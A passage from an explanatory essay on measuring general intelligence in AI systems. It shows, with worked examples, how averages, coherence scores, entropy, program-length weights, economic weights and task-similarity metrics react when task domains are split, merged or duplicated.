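Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point above the published total. With the published domain scores, the coherence score comes to about 23%.

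GPT-5 scores 16% at p = 0 only because of the floor, since its true geometric mean is zero. The published scores would give about 31% with a floor of one thousandth and about 8% with a floor of one billionth, and no memory test could distinguish between these two floors.

In the running example, A has a coherence score of 0.526 and B has 0.551. Listing chess as three equally weighted domains changes these to 0.650 and 0.434, so the ranking reverses, as it does with a plain average. The next table repeats the test on GPT-5, again merging storage and retrieval into their ordinary average. All its figures except the published total of 57% are calculated here from the published domain scores.

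| How the total is computed | Ten domains | Merged, nine equal weights | Merged, with 20% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57.0% | 61.1% | 57.0% |
| Geometric mean, no floor | 0% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| Coherence score | 23.3% | 53.6% | 48.7% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The coherence score more than doubles under a merger that changes the ordinary average by four points. Correct weights completely remove the change in the ordinary average but barely reduce the change in the coherence score.

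Using the coherence measure within domains as well does not fix this, although the same approach works for the geometric mean. On that measure, storage and retrieval together score about 4.8%. With 20% of the weight on that merged domain, GPT-5's total is 36%, still far from 23%. The totals differ because the measure is not decomposable. Leinster proves that a mean of positive scores must be a power mean with one fixed p if it is symmetric, strictly increasing and decomposable, and if multiplying all the scores by some factor multiplies the mean by the same factor. Fourati's average over many values of p is not a power mean, so, ignoring the floor, it cannot be decomposable. Each point on his curve allows regrouping if the domain scores use the same p, but no single score for a merged domain works for all the points.

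Fourati writes that his measure depends only on the task scores and not on "domain boundaries". The formula does accept any list of scores and needs no theory of human abilities, but the result still depends on how domains are divided. He also applied the measure to seventeen AI benchmarks, treating each as an independent capability, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 67%. Two of the seventeen test how well AI agents write code, so coding counts twice, as it would in a plain average.

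He supports the measure by comparing it with harder tests. GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But the match depends on counting storage and retrieval as separate domains. If they were counted as one, the coherence score would be near 54%, and the same comparison would count against the measure.

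None of this refutes Fourati's main point that an ordinary average can hide a serious defect. He also says that any total needs interpreting in light of the benchmarks behind it. But if a rule is very sensitive to weak domains, its score can change a lot when a weak domain is merged with a stronger one.

### The lowest score

As p goes to negative infinity, the power mean approaches the minimum, so in the limit the total is the agent's lowest score. A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.3, so A ranks ahead, even though B leads on the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the coherence score.

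Copying a task does not change the minimum, even without weights, because the copy only repeats a score already on the list. With a hundred copies of the chess task, A still scores 0.4 and B still scores 0.3. The minimum also has split-merge invariance, provided that each domain's score is the lowest score among its parts. The last row of the table above changes because it merges storage and retrieval by averaging. Leinster notes that the minimum is decomposable but is not a quasi-arithmetic mean, because it is not strictly increasing.

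This loss is unavoidable. Suppose an unweighted rule is consistent, decomposable and strictly increasing, and ignores copies. Let m be its result for the scores 0.9 and 0.4.

1. The list 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 must also give m, since the extra 0.9 is a copy.
2. Decomposability allows us to replace one 0.9 and the 0.4 with their mean, m, written twice. The list 0.9, m, m therefore gives m.
3. Dropping the repeated m as a copy, the list 0.9, m gives m.
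4. By consistency, the list m, m gives m as well. Changing one m to 0.9 has made no difference, which a strictly increasing rule permits only if m = 0.9.

The same argument applied to the list 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 gives m = 0.4, a contradiction. Therefore, under any unweighted rule that allows regrouping and ignores copies, some improvements do not raise the score.

An ordinary average stays the same if every task is copied the same number of times. For example, listing chess, language and navigation twice each doesn't change the score. Leinster proves that this holds for any symmetric, consistent and decomposable mean. But the average can change if some tasks are copied more than others. A weighted average can avoid this if the original and its copy divide the original's weight between them, but someone has to notice that the new task is a copy.

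The minimum avoids this work, but it ignores every score except the lowest. A gets the same total as an agent that scores 0.4 on everything, despite its excellent chess. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get a total of 0 on the ten-domain list because neither can store new memories, so the minimum shows no progress between 2023 and 2025. Fourati rejects it as "too sparse to be practical", since the total rises only when the weakest domain improves.

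Taking the minimum also means that failure at a single task can determine the whole score. One part of the AI speed domain is moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, and a system that fails at this would score 0 even if it excelled at everything else. Adding tasks can never raise the minimum, and since every real agent is very bad at something, everyone's score gets closer to zero as the evaluator tests more widely.

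### Breadth as entropy

Another approach is to measure breadth separately from skill. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel announced a measure of an agent's "degree of generality" in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), and hoped it would make the distinction between general and narrow AI rigorous. His later overview, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), gives a formula for what he calls intellectual breadth.

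Goertzel considers contexts, each of which combines an environment, a goal and a period of time. For each context, he divides the agent's expected success by the computing resources it used, then multiplies by a weight for how much the environment and the goal matter. Dividing each of these numbers by their total turns them into shares that sum to 1. Breadth is the Shannon entropy of the shares:

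H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + … + pₙ log₂(1/pₙ)

Entropy is zero if all the agent's success is in one context, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, if the success is spread evenly over n contexts. Goertzel regards breadth as largely independent of how capable the agent is. An agent that scores 0.1 on chess, language and navigation has the same breadth, log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, as one that scores 1.0 on all three.

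If we ignore resources and weight the domains equally, A's shares are 0.529, 0.235 and 0.235, which give an entropy of 1.468 bits. B's shares are 0.167, 0.444 and 0.389, which give 1.481 bits, so B is very slightly broader.

The grouping rule, which Leinster derives as part of a more general chain rule, gives the exact change in entropy from a split. Dividing one share into parts increases the entropy by the size of that share times the entropy of the division. For an agent with equal scores, chess has a share of 1/3. Dividing it equally among openings, middlegames and endgames adds 1/3 × 1.585 = 0.528 bits, so the agent's breadth rises from 1.585 to 2.113 bits. The parts have weights of 1/9 each, which add up to the original 1/3, but entropy still increases because it counts distinctions and the new list contains more of them.

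The increase is largest for the agent that depends most on chess. After the split, A has 2.307 bits and B has 1.745, so the agent that excels only at chess now looks much broader than the one that is good at both language and navigation. Dividing each result by the maximum possible for a list of that length doesn't help, because A rises from 93% to 99% of the maximum while B falls from 93% to 75%.

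A better repair is to compare an agent's shares with the weights of the domains. Relative entropy does this by adding up pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/wᵢ) over the domains. It is zero when the agent's success is spread in proportion to the weights and grows as the two diverge. A has 0.117 bits and B has 0.104, both before and after the split, because dividing a share and its weight by three leaves their ratio unchanged. This works as long as the agent does equally well on all the parts. If it doesn't, the agent looks less broad on a finer list, which shows unevenness that a coarser one averages away.

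*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) measures breadth across levels of difficulty instead of across domains. It plots an agent's average success on tasks at each level and measures generality by the spread of success along this curve. The curve can distinguish two systems with the same overall average, such as one that fails only at trivial tasks and one that fails only at the hardest. Since the method never sorts tasks into domains, splitting chess into several domains or merging it with another cannot change the result.

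Adding copies of a task can still change the score. The paper criticizes an ordinary average because it "changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks", but each point on the paper's own curve is also an average over a sample of tasks. If the running example consists of one chess task, one language task and one navigation task, all equally difficult, then A's success at that difficulty is 0.567. Adding a copy of the chess task raises it to 0.650.

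## Weighting tasks directly instead of domains

A base measure gives each task a weight before anyone sorts the tasks into domains, so the domains are only headings in a report and don't affect the total.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) uses the term "weighted intelligence measure" for any weighted sum of an agent's results on tasks, provided no weight is negative. Even a measure that gives chess all the weight qualifies, so preferring one set of weights to another requires reasons beyond this definition.

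### Weights from program length

Legg and Hutter wanted weights that did not depend on any particular culture or species. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe a task as an environment that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The rewards define the goal, so a chess environment might give a reward for winning. The total reward in an environment never exceeds 1, and an agent's score there, V, is its expected total reward.

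There are infinitely many environments, even counting only those that a computer could simulate, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter use the length of computer programs instead:

universal intelligence = sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ) over all computable environments μ

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weights add up to less than 1, but dividing each by their total would fix this without changing how any two agents compare.

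Redrawing domains changes only the order in which we add these terms. Since no term is negative, the order does not affect the total, even in an infinite sum.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter consider 10 the more intelligent answer, and give simple environments more weight so that agents who reason this way do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The principle is advice for an agent that does not know which environment it is in, and it takes a further argument to show that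 an evaluator should care more about success in simple environments.

Adding variants of a task can also increase the total weight of its family. Chess on a mirrored board is a separate environment because the agent sees different positions, but its program needs only a short extra instruction. Suppose chess, language and navigation are the only environments, and each has a shortest program of 10 bits. Each then has a third of the weight. If four variants of chess with shortest programs of 12 bits are added, each has a quarter of the weight of ordinary chess, so together they weigh as much as ordinary chess. The chess family then has half of the total weight. If both agents play the variants as well as they play ordinary chess, A scores 0.650 and B scores 0.525.

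Legg and Hutter's sum already contains every computable environment, so nobody can add copies to it. But kinds of task with many variants that have short descriptions still count for more than kinds with few.

Exact duplicates are easier to handle. The 2007 formula counts an environment once, however many programs produce it. Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describes a sum over programs, which, read literally, would count an environment once for each program that produces it. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a closely related weighting in which every program adds to the weight of the environment it produces.

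### How much the reference machine matters

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so Kolmogorov complexity requires a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Changing the reference machine can change which agent scores higher.

In the toy example without variants, suppose another machine needs 9 bits for chess and still needs 10 for language and navigation. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and A overtakes B by 0.650 to 0.525. Shortening the chess program by one bit has the same effect as listing chess twice in a plain average. More generally, listing chess k times is equivalent to shortening its program by log₂ k bits, which is fewer than 7 bits for a hundred listings.

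Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of that translation program. This constant is often small compared with the programs themselves. However, Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *I.G*, a set of working notes, that the constant appears in the exponent of the weights. If two machines can simulate each other with 20-bit translation programs, switching between them could raise or lower an environment's weight by a factor of up to about a million.

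*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that a suitable choice of machine can make an agent's total depend almost entirely on its result in any single environment. On a machine that gives chess an extremely short description, A would score close to 0.9 and B close to 0.3.

Leike and Hutter prove that a weighting can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action. They consider an environment where one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and another leads to no reward, and they construct a weighting that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the unrewarded one scores below 0.001.

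The same method works against AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. If the environment punishes AIXI's first action, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to zero while other agents score almost 1. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score.

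These machines are artificial, and Leike and Hutter call the ones behind their main results unnatural. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine can affect how agents compare. They suggested using only simple machines and expected switching between them to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But it is hard to say which machines are simple or natural without first choosing a machine to judge them by. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to find a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. They also consider requiring short translators to and from a reference machine, but this still requires choosing the reference machine.

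*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) partly answers this by arguing that if some class of machines is especially suitable for learning from data, that class cannot allow arbitrary weights. This gives a condition that a natural class would have to meet, but does not identify one.

An evaluator who fixes the machine before testing any agents cannot adjust it afterwards to favour one of them. This is an advantage over a list of domains that anyone can redraw, even though the machine is still an arbitrary choice.

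*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still bases its levels of AI on this measure, which it describes as average performance across all computable tasks. The weights in this average are very uneven. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which scores very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Similarly, if chess, language and navigation all need long programs, the ranking of A and B would depend mostly on very simple environments that are not in our example.

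Nobody can compute the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it from a random sample of programs. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) instead replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a difficulty weight. This is practical, but adding a copy of a task with its own weight can change the score, as it does in a plain average.

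### An average over a chosen scope

One can choose the weights openly instead of looking for neutral ones. The AI researcher François Chollet does this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His measure includes a value for reaching a given level of skill at each task, and he calls these values a subjective frame of reference. Someone interested in human-like intelligence would assign high values to tasks that matter to humans and zero to the rest.

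Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns rather than how well it performs. In simplified form,

intelligence over a scope = average of (value of task × learning efficiency on task) over all tasks in the scope

The scope is the set of tasks the evaluator wants to cover. Efficiency is higher if a task demands more generalization beyond the training examples, and lower if the system started with more relevant knowledge or received more relevant information during training. Chollet defines these quantities in terms of program lengths, so they also depend on a reference machine.

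If we treat the results of A and B as learning efficiencies and give each of the three tasks a value of 1, the averages are again 0.567 and 0.600. If an evaluator then replaces chess with openings, middlegames and endgames, each with a value of 1, A overtakes B, as in a plain average over domains.

Splitting a task can change the score even if the values of its parts add up to the original value. If each of the three parts of chess has a value of 1/3, the sums are still 1.7 for A and 1.8 for B. But the averages drop to 0.34 and 0.36 because there are now five tasks to divide by instead of three. B stays ahead, though both agents look less intelligent than before. Dividing by the total value of the tasks, which is still 3, restores the original scores.

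A fair comparison also requires using the same scope for both agents. Chollet defines a system's scope as all the tasks of non-zero value that it can learn to a sufficient level. If that level is 0.6, A's scope is chess, and B's is language and navigation. If each agent's average covered only its own scope, A would get 0.9 and B 0.75, although B can learn more of the tasks. The space of tasks may also be infinite, and an average is then undefined without a base measure.

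Copies count in full because Chollet assumes, for simplicity, that a system carries nothing over from one task to another. He notes that his definitions could also cover a system that keeps learning from task to task. Such a system would need almost no generalization for a mirrored version of a chess task it had already learned, so its efficiency on the copy would be close to zero. The copy would no longer give chess extra credit, but it would still count as a fourth task, lowering A's average from 0.567 to about 0.425 and B's from 0.600 to about 0.45.

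### Weights from use and economic value

Chollet leaves it to the evaluator to decide what each task is worth. One could instead look at how often people perform a task or how much they pay for it:

weight of a task = money paid for the task ÷ money paid for all tasks

Suppose an economy pays 10 million dollars a year for chess coaching, 60 million for language work and 30 million for navigation. Weighting each task by its share of this pay gives weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.72. There is no market in abilities, and the closest thing to one is the prices that wages put on work. Using wages, however, means relying on the market valuations that Yudkowsky distrusted.

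Repetition is meant to affect the scores when it reflects demand. If people start buying three times as much chess coaching at the same price, its share rises to 30 million out of 120 million, and the scores become 0.525 for A and 0.650 for B, because chess has become a bigger part of what people need done. If an evaluator instead lists chess coaching three times without any change in spending, the three entries share the original 10 million and the scores stay the same. A mirrored chess task that nobody would pay for has no weight. A rule that removed every effect of repetition would also remove the information about demand, and this objection matters for methods that derive weights from test results.

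An evaluator cannot test every kind of paid work, so a list of occupations is a natural starting point. Suppose it has one chess occupation, one language occupation and one navigation occupation, and the evaluator tests the same number of tasks from each. Although the tasks come from real jobs, occupations work like conventional domains in a plain average. So dividing chess coaches into opening, middlegame and endgame coaches would put A ahead.

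Weighting each occupation by its total wages avoids this. The three kinds of chess coach together still earn 10 million, so the scores remain 0.45 and 0.72. How occupations are divided can still affect the scores if the evaluator includes only large ones. With a minimum of 8 million in total wages, chess coaching qualifies as one occupation, but if it were split into three equal parts, each would earn about 3.3 million and be excluded. Language and navigation would then have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, giving A a score of 0.40 and B a score of 0.77.

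Wages are also hard to divide among the tasks within an occupation. Employers usually pay for a job as a whole, so wages do not show how much of a coach's pay is for analysing openings and how much is for explaining them to a pupil. If experts divide the wage by judgement, they may give an activity more weight when the list describes it in more detail, as people did in the experiments on splitting bias.

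Even perfect data would not settle whose needs should count. Hernández-Orallo notes that not all humans face the same set of tasks, and other animals differ even more. Weights based on wages also ignore unpaid work, and they change when prices do. If cheap software came to do most language work and spending on it collapsed, the weight on language would fall and so would B's score, although B had not changed. This is reasonable for a measure of current economic usefulness, but less so for a measure of intelligence.

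### Generality up to a level of difficulty

Measuring breadth across levels of difficulty, as in *On the Measure of a Model*, also avoids domains. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) wanted a measure of generality that did not rely on predefined subdomains. They call an agent fully general if it succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

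They motivate this with two imaginary agents that both average 0.625 across six tasks. The first gets at least some credit on every task, while the second fails two of them completely, so the first looks more general. But each task consists of four smaller items, and if one sorts these 24 items into four domains instead, the first agent fails every item in one domain. Sorting the items by difficulty changes the verdict again, because the second agent is reliable on easy items and mostly fails hard ones, while the first is unreliable at every level.

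If ψ(h) is an agent's average success on tasks of difficulty h, capability is the area under this curve:

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second integral gives more weight to success at higher difficulties:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

Generality is then defined through the spread of the curve:

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1 ÷ S

If an agent succeeds at every task up to difficulty 2 and fails at all harder ones, its capability is 2, M is also 2, and the spread is √(4 − 4) = 0, so its generality is infinite. An agent that succeeds at half the tasks of every difficulty from 0 to 4 also has a capability of 2, but M is 4 and the spread is √(8 − 4) = 2, so its generality is 0.5.

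To apply this to A and B, we need to know how difficult their tasks are. Suppose that navigation tasks have difficulties from 0 to 1, language tasks from 1 to 2 and chess tasks from 2 to 3. Also suppose that each agent's success is constant within each range. The table compares this order with its reverse.

| Order from easy to hard | Capability of A | Capability of B | Generality of A | Generality of B |
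|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, language, chess | 1.70 | 1.80 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Chess, language, navigation | 1.70 | 1.80 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

B is more general if chess is the hardest of the three, because B's failures are then mostly on hard tasks, and A is more general if chess is the easiest. Capability is the same in both cases because each range of difficulty is equally wide. Calculating the measure requires knowing how hard each task is, but not which tasks are chess tasks.

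Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also found that the definition of difficulty affects results on real data. They analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. One definition of a flower's difficulty was the share of its ten most similar neighbours that belonged to a different species. Another was the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify it. The most capable program was a neural network under the first definition and a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, under the second. The most general program also changed with the definition.

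The choice of tasks still matters, because adding copies of a task can change the curve wherever different kinds of task are equally difficult. Suppose that navigation tasks have difficulties from 0 to 1, and that there is one chess task and one language task at every level from 1 to 2. A's capability is then 0.4 + 0.65 = 1.05 and B's is 0.7 + 0.55 = 1.25. With three copies of each chess task, A rises to 1.175 and B falls to 1.125, so A becomes more capable than B.

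Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried two ways of counting similar tasks in a study of 23 AI systems on 49 video games, each with five variants. They treated all 245 variants as separate tasks in one analysis and combined the variants of each game in the other. This check is useful but not demanding, because every game had the same number of variants, and even an ordinary average stays the same when every task is copied the same number of times.

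In the 2018 notes, Hernández-Orallo describes a way of choosing tasks that would limit the effect of copies. It first gives equal weight to every level of difficulty within some range, where a task's difficulty is the length of its simplest solution. It then divides each level's weight equally among the possible solutions of that difficulty, and each solution's weight among the tasks it solves. If one program solves four chess tasks, those tasks share that program's weight. The method also makes the reference machine less important, because the constant from switching machines shifts the difficulty scale instead of multiplying the weights. Hernández-Orallo adds that two machines could still produce quite different scales and scores.

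This handles copies that have exactly the same solution, but near-copies are harder. A program that plays chess on a mirrored board may first have to flip the board, so it differs from one that plays ordinary chess. The two would then count as separate solutions, although they share almost all their code.

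## Grouping tasks by structure

Programs for mirrored and ordinary chess share code, which suggests a way to recognise near-copies. An evaluator could group two tasks together when their descriptions share most of their content. This would only require a way to measure how much one description adds to the other, so the evaluator would not have to decide what chess is.

### How much two descriptions share

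Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), has a conditional version, K(x given y), the length of the shortest program that produces x from the input y. If x is mirrored chess and y is ordinary chess, the program only has to flip the board, so K(x given y) is small even though K(x) is not. If y doesn't help produce x, K(x given y) is about as large as K(x).

Li, Chen and colleagues (2004), in *The Similarity Metric*, used these lengths to define the normalized information distance between any two objects that a computer can store:

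distance(x, y) = max{K(x given y), K(y given x)} ÷ max{K(x), K(y)}

(Strictly, the program takes the shortest program for y as input instead of y itself, which makes little difference.) The distance is about 0 if each object is easy to produce from the other, and about 1 if they have nothing in common. One minus the distance is the share of the more complex object's information that the other also contains.

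The denominator is needed because an absolute distance overstates the differences between long objects. Li and colleagues give the example of two related bacteria, *H. influenzae* with about 1.9 million base pairs of DNA and *E. coli* with about 4.8 million. Producing the longer genome from the shorter one takes a lot of extra information, so the numerator alone would place *H. influenzae* closer to an unrelated bacterium with a short genome. It would also overstate the differences between tasks with long rulebooks.

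The distance is universal in the sense that if two objects are close by any other computable distance that doesn't put too many objects near each other, they are at least as close by this one, apart from a small error. Without the condition on the other distances, one of them could treat all board games as identical because they use a board.

A distance between tasks doesn't determine the domains by itself, because the evaluator still has to choose how close two tasks must be to share one. If chess openings, middlegames and endgames are each 0.1 from the others, a cut-off of 0.2 makes chess one domain and B leads, while a cut-off of 0.05 makes it three and A leads. Any cut-off also has trouble with chains of similar tasks. Many slight changes to the rules of chess can produce a game that has little to do with chess, with no obvious point at which the domain ends.

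### Counting shared content once

We can avoid the cut-off by weighting tasks by the information they add. In a made-up example, suppose that chess openings, chess middlegames, chess endgames, language and navigation each take 100 bits to describe on their own. Once one chess task has been described, each further one adds only 10 bits, because the first description already covers the board, the pieces and the rules. Language and navigation share nothing with chess or with each other.

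The five descriptions take 500 bits separately, including 300 for chess. Together they take 320 bits, including 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 for chess.

| How the evaluator sets the weights | Weight of chess | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate descriptions | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.480 |
| One joint description | 0.375 | 0.588 | 0.581 |
| Chess as a single task | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.600 |

The joint description removes most of the extra weight, but not quite enough for B to regain the lead. B would stay ahead only if each further chess task added at most 8 bits.

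Exact copies of a task have almost no effect. A thousand copies add about ten bits in total, which is what it takes to state how many there are. But near-copies keep adding weight. If each chess task after the first adds 10 bits, chess has 200 of 400 bits with eleven tasks and 1,090 of 1,290, or 84% of the weight, with a hundred. This may be right if each new task tests something different, but otherwise 10 bits per task is too much.

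Description lengths don't add up in the way invariance requires, either. Suppose an evaluator groups openings and middlegames into one domain, endgames and language into another, and navigation into a third, and weights each domain by the length of its joint description. The lengths are 110, 200 and 100 bits, which sum to 410 instead of 320 because the second domain's description has to include chess again. A's score becomes 0.656 and B's 0.520. To prevent this, the evaluator has to assign the 320 bits to individual tasks before forming any domains.

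Bits can be assigned to the chess tasks in more than one way. If openings come first, they get 100 bits, and middlegames and endgames get 10 each. Li and colleagues note that the total number of bits is the same in either order, up to a constant, but the individual shares differ. If A scores 1.0 on openings, 0.9 on middlegames and 0.8 on endgames, then A's total score is 0.616 when openings come first, which is ahead of B's 0.581, but falls to 0.559 when endgames come first, which is behind B. Giving each chess task 40 bits is fairer and produces a base measure.

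A more basic problem is that a long description doesn't make a task important. A task of copying out 320 random bits would take 320 bits to describe and share nothing with the other tasks, so it would get half of the total weight. Legg and Hutter's weights instead favour tasks with short descriptions. The evaluator can avoid the problem by using shared content only to group tasks and setting their weights by some other method.

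Similar descriptions also may not imply similar tests. Changing a few words in the rules of chess can produce a game in which delivering checkmate loses. A program that used a fixed, strong chess strategy would lose almost every game under the new rules, but a person who understood chess would adapt within minutes, which is why some people treat K(x given y) as a theory of transfer.

### Compressors in place of the shortest program

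Nobody can compute K, so nobody can compute the distance. Li and colleagues replace the shortest program with the output of an ordinary file compressor such as gzip. If Z(x) is the compressed size of a file and xy is the two files joined together, then

compression distance = (Z(xy) − min{Z(x), Z(y)}) ÷ max{Z(x), Z(y)}

Two files that compress to 100 bits each and to 110 bits when joined are at a distance of 0.1.

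They tried this on mitochondrial DNA from 20 mammals. Biologists disagreed about whether primates, rodents or a group that includes cats, horses and whales were the most distantly related to the other two, and different genes supported different answers. The compressed genomes supported one of the existing hypotheses. They also compared translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 52 languages and got a family tree that largely matched the views of linguists. These are good results for a method that uses no knowledge of biology or grammar, but genomes and translations are long texts in a common format, which descriptions of tasks usually aren't.

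The compressed size of a file can never be much smaller than K, but it can be far larger. A very short program can generate a million digits of pi, but gzip finds no pattern in them beyond the limited set of characters. Gzip also looks for repetitions only within about 32 kilobytes, so two identical files of random data, each longer than that, would appear unrelated. Two chess tasks could look different merely because they use different notations for the moves.

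*Normalized Web Distance and Word Similarity* (2009) says that replacing K with a compressor takes "a leap of faith". *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* adds that the theory behind the ideal distance may not hold for the practical one, and claims only that the compression distance is nearly universal relative to the compressor in use. An evaluator who used this distance to group tasks would therefore have to choose a compressor and a format for describing the tasks, and either choice could change the groups.

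### Different labels, the same problem

For tasks that consist of a series of decisions and are described as Markov decision processes, there is an exact notion of sameness that ignores notation. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) defines a Markov decision process as having a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability T(s, a, s′) that this leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

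A homomorphism translates one such process into another. It turns each state s into a state f(s) and each action a available there into an action gₛ(a), and has to meet two conditions. Writing R̄ and T̄ for the rewards and probabilities of the second process, they are

R̄(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

T̄(f(s), gₛ(a), f(s′)) = sum of T(s, a, s″) over all states s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

Under the first condition, corresponding actions earn the same reward. Under the second, they lead to corresponding states with the same probability. The sum is needed because several states of the first process may translate into a single state of the second process.

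Consider a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, without repeating any, until one of them holds three numbers that add up to 15. It looks like arithmetic, but it is noughts and crosses. Write the numbers in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. Choosing 5 is therefore the same move as playing in the centre. Each state in one task has exactly one counterpart in the other, and if the opponent also plays the same way after translation, the two tasks have identical rewards and probabilities. One can also merge positions that are rotations or reflections of each other, which leaves only three first moves to consider: a corner, an edge and the centre.

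Ravindran and Barto introduced these homomorphisms in 2001. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) explains that a way of playing the second process keeps the same expected reward when it is translated back into the first by dividing each action's probability equally among the actions that correspond to it. The best way of playing one process is then also the best way of playing the other.

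By this standard, mirrored endgames are the same problem. Castling is no longer possible in them, so left and right are interchangeable, and each endgame translates exactly into its mirror image. It doesn't matter that a program needs extra code to flip the board. But openings and endgames are still different problems, so the standard wouldn't prevent someone from listing chess as three domains.

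Treating tasks with exactly the same structure as copies may also hide a difference worth testing. Most people find the number game harder than noughts and crosses because they can't see the lines. If an agent scores 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other, an evaluator who treats them as copies must keep one score or average the two, and loses the information that the agent copes badly with an unfamiliar presentation.

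The definition is also strict in that it can separate two tasks that are equivalent for planning. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) studies simplified versions of decision problems whose solutions can be carried out in the original problem. It proves that every homomorphism gives such a simplification, but that some of these simplifications don't come from a homomorphism.

Exact matching fails more often because of small numerical differences. Suppose two chess endgames are identical except that a draw is worth 0.50 points in one and 0.51 in the other. Their rewards differ, so they don't match exactly, although hardly anyone would call them separate tasks.

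Bisimulation distances deal with this. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, describe distances that are zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and that respond to changes in the rewards and probabilities. A common version is

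d(s, t) = largest value over all actions a of |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ × W(s, t, a)

W compares the outcomes of taking action a in s and in t. It is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution of outcomes into the other. That distance is itself measured with d, so one computes d by starting from a guess and repeating the calculation until the values stop changing. The best achievable totals from s and t differ by at most d(s, t). In the example of the two endgames, d is at most 0.01.

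This distance was designed to compare states within one process, but *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a generalized version that compares states of different processes. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that a computer can find the exactly bisimilar states in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the process. This is still impractical for chess, which has far too many positions to list. The distance also depends on how the evaluator scores the tasks. If a win is worth 1 point in one task and 0.5 in another, the tasks may be up to 0.5 apart even though the moves and the best strategy are identical.

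### Grouping tasks by what they demand

Few real tasks come with a complete list of states and probabilities. A looser approach is to rate what each task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this for 16,108 test questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing AI benchmarks.

Their method rates every question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). Eleven scales cover capabilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, meaning how unusual the question is, and volume, which depends on how long a competent human would need to answer it. A 19th number measures how hard it is to guess the answer. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away may rate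 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o did the rating, following written descriptions of each level. Zhou and colleagues compared a sample of its ratings with the consensus of five people and reported an average agreement of 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

They then read off an AI system's ability on each scale:

1. For each level of the scale, keep the questions at that level that have no higher rating on any other scale.
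2. Calculate the share of these questions that the system answers correctly.
3. Fit a falling, S-shaped curve to the results for the different levels.
4. Find the level at which the curve reaches 50%. This is the system's ability.

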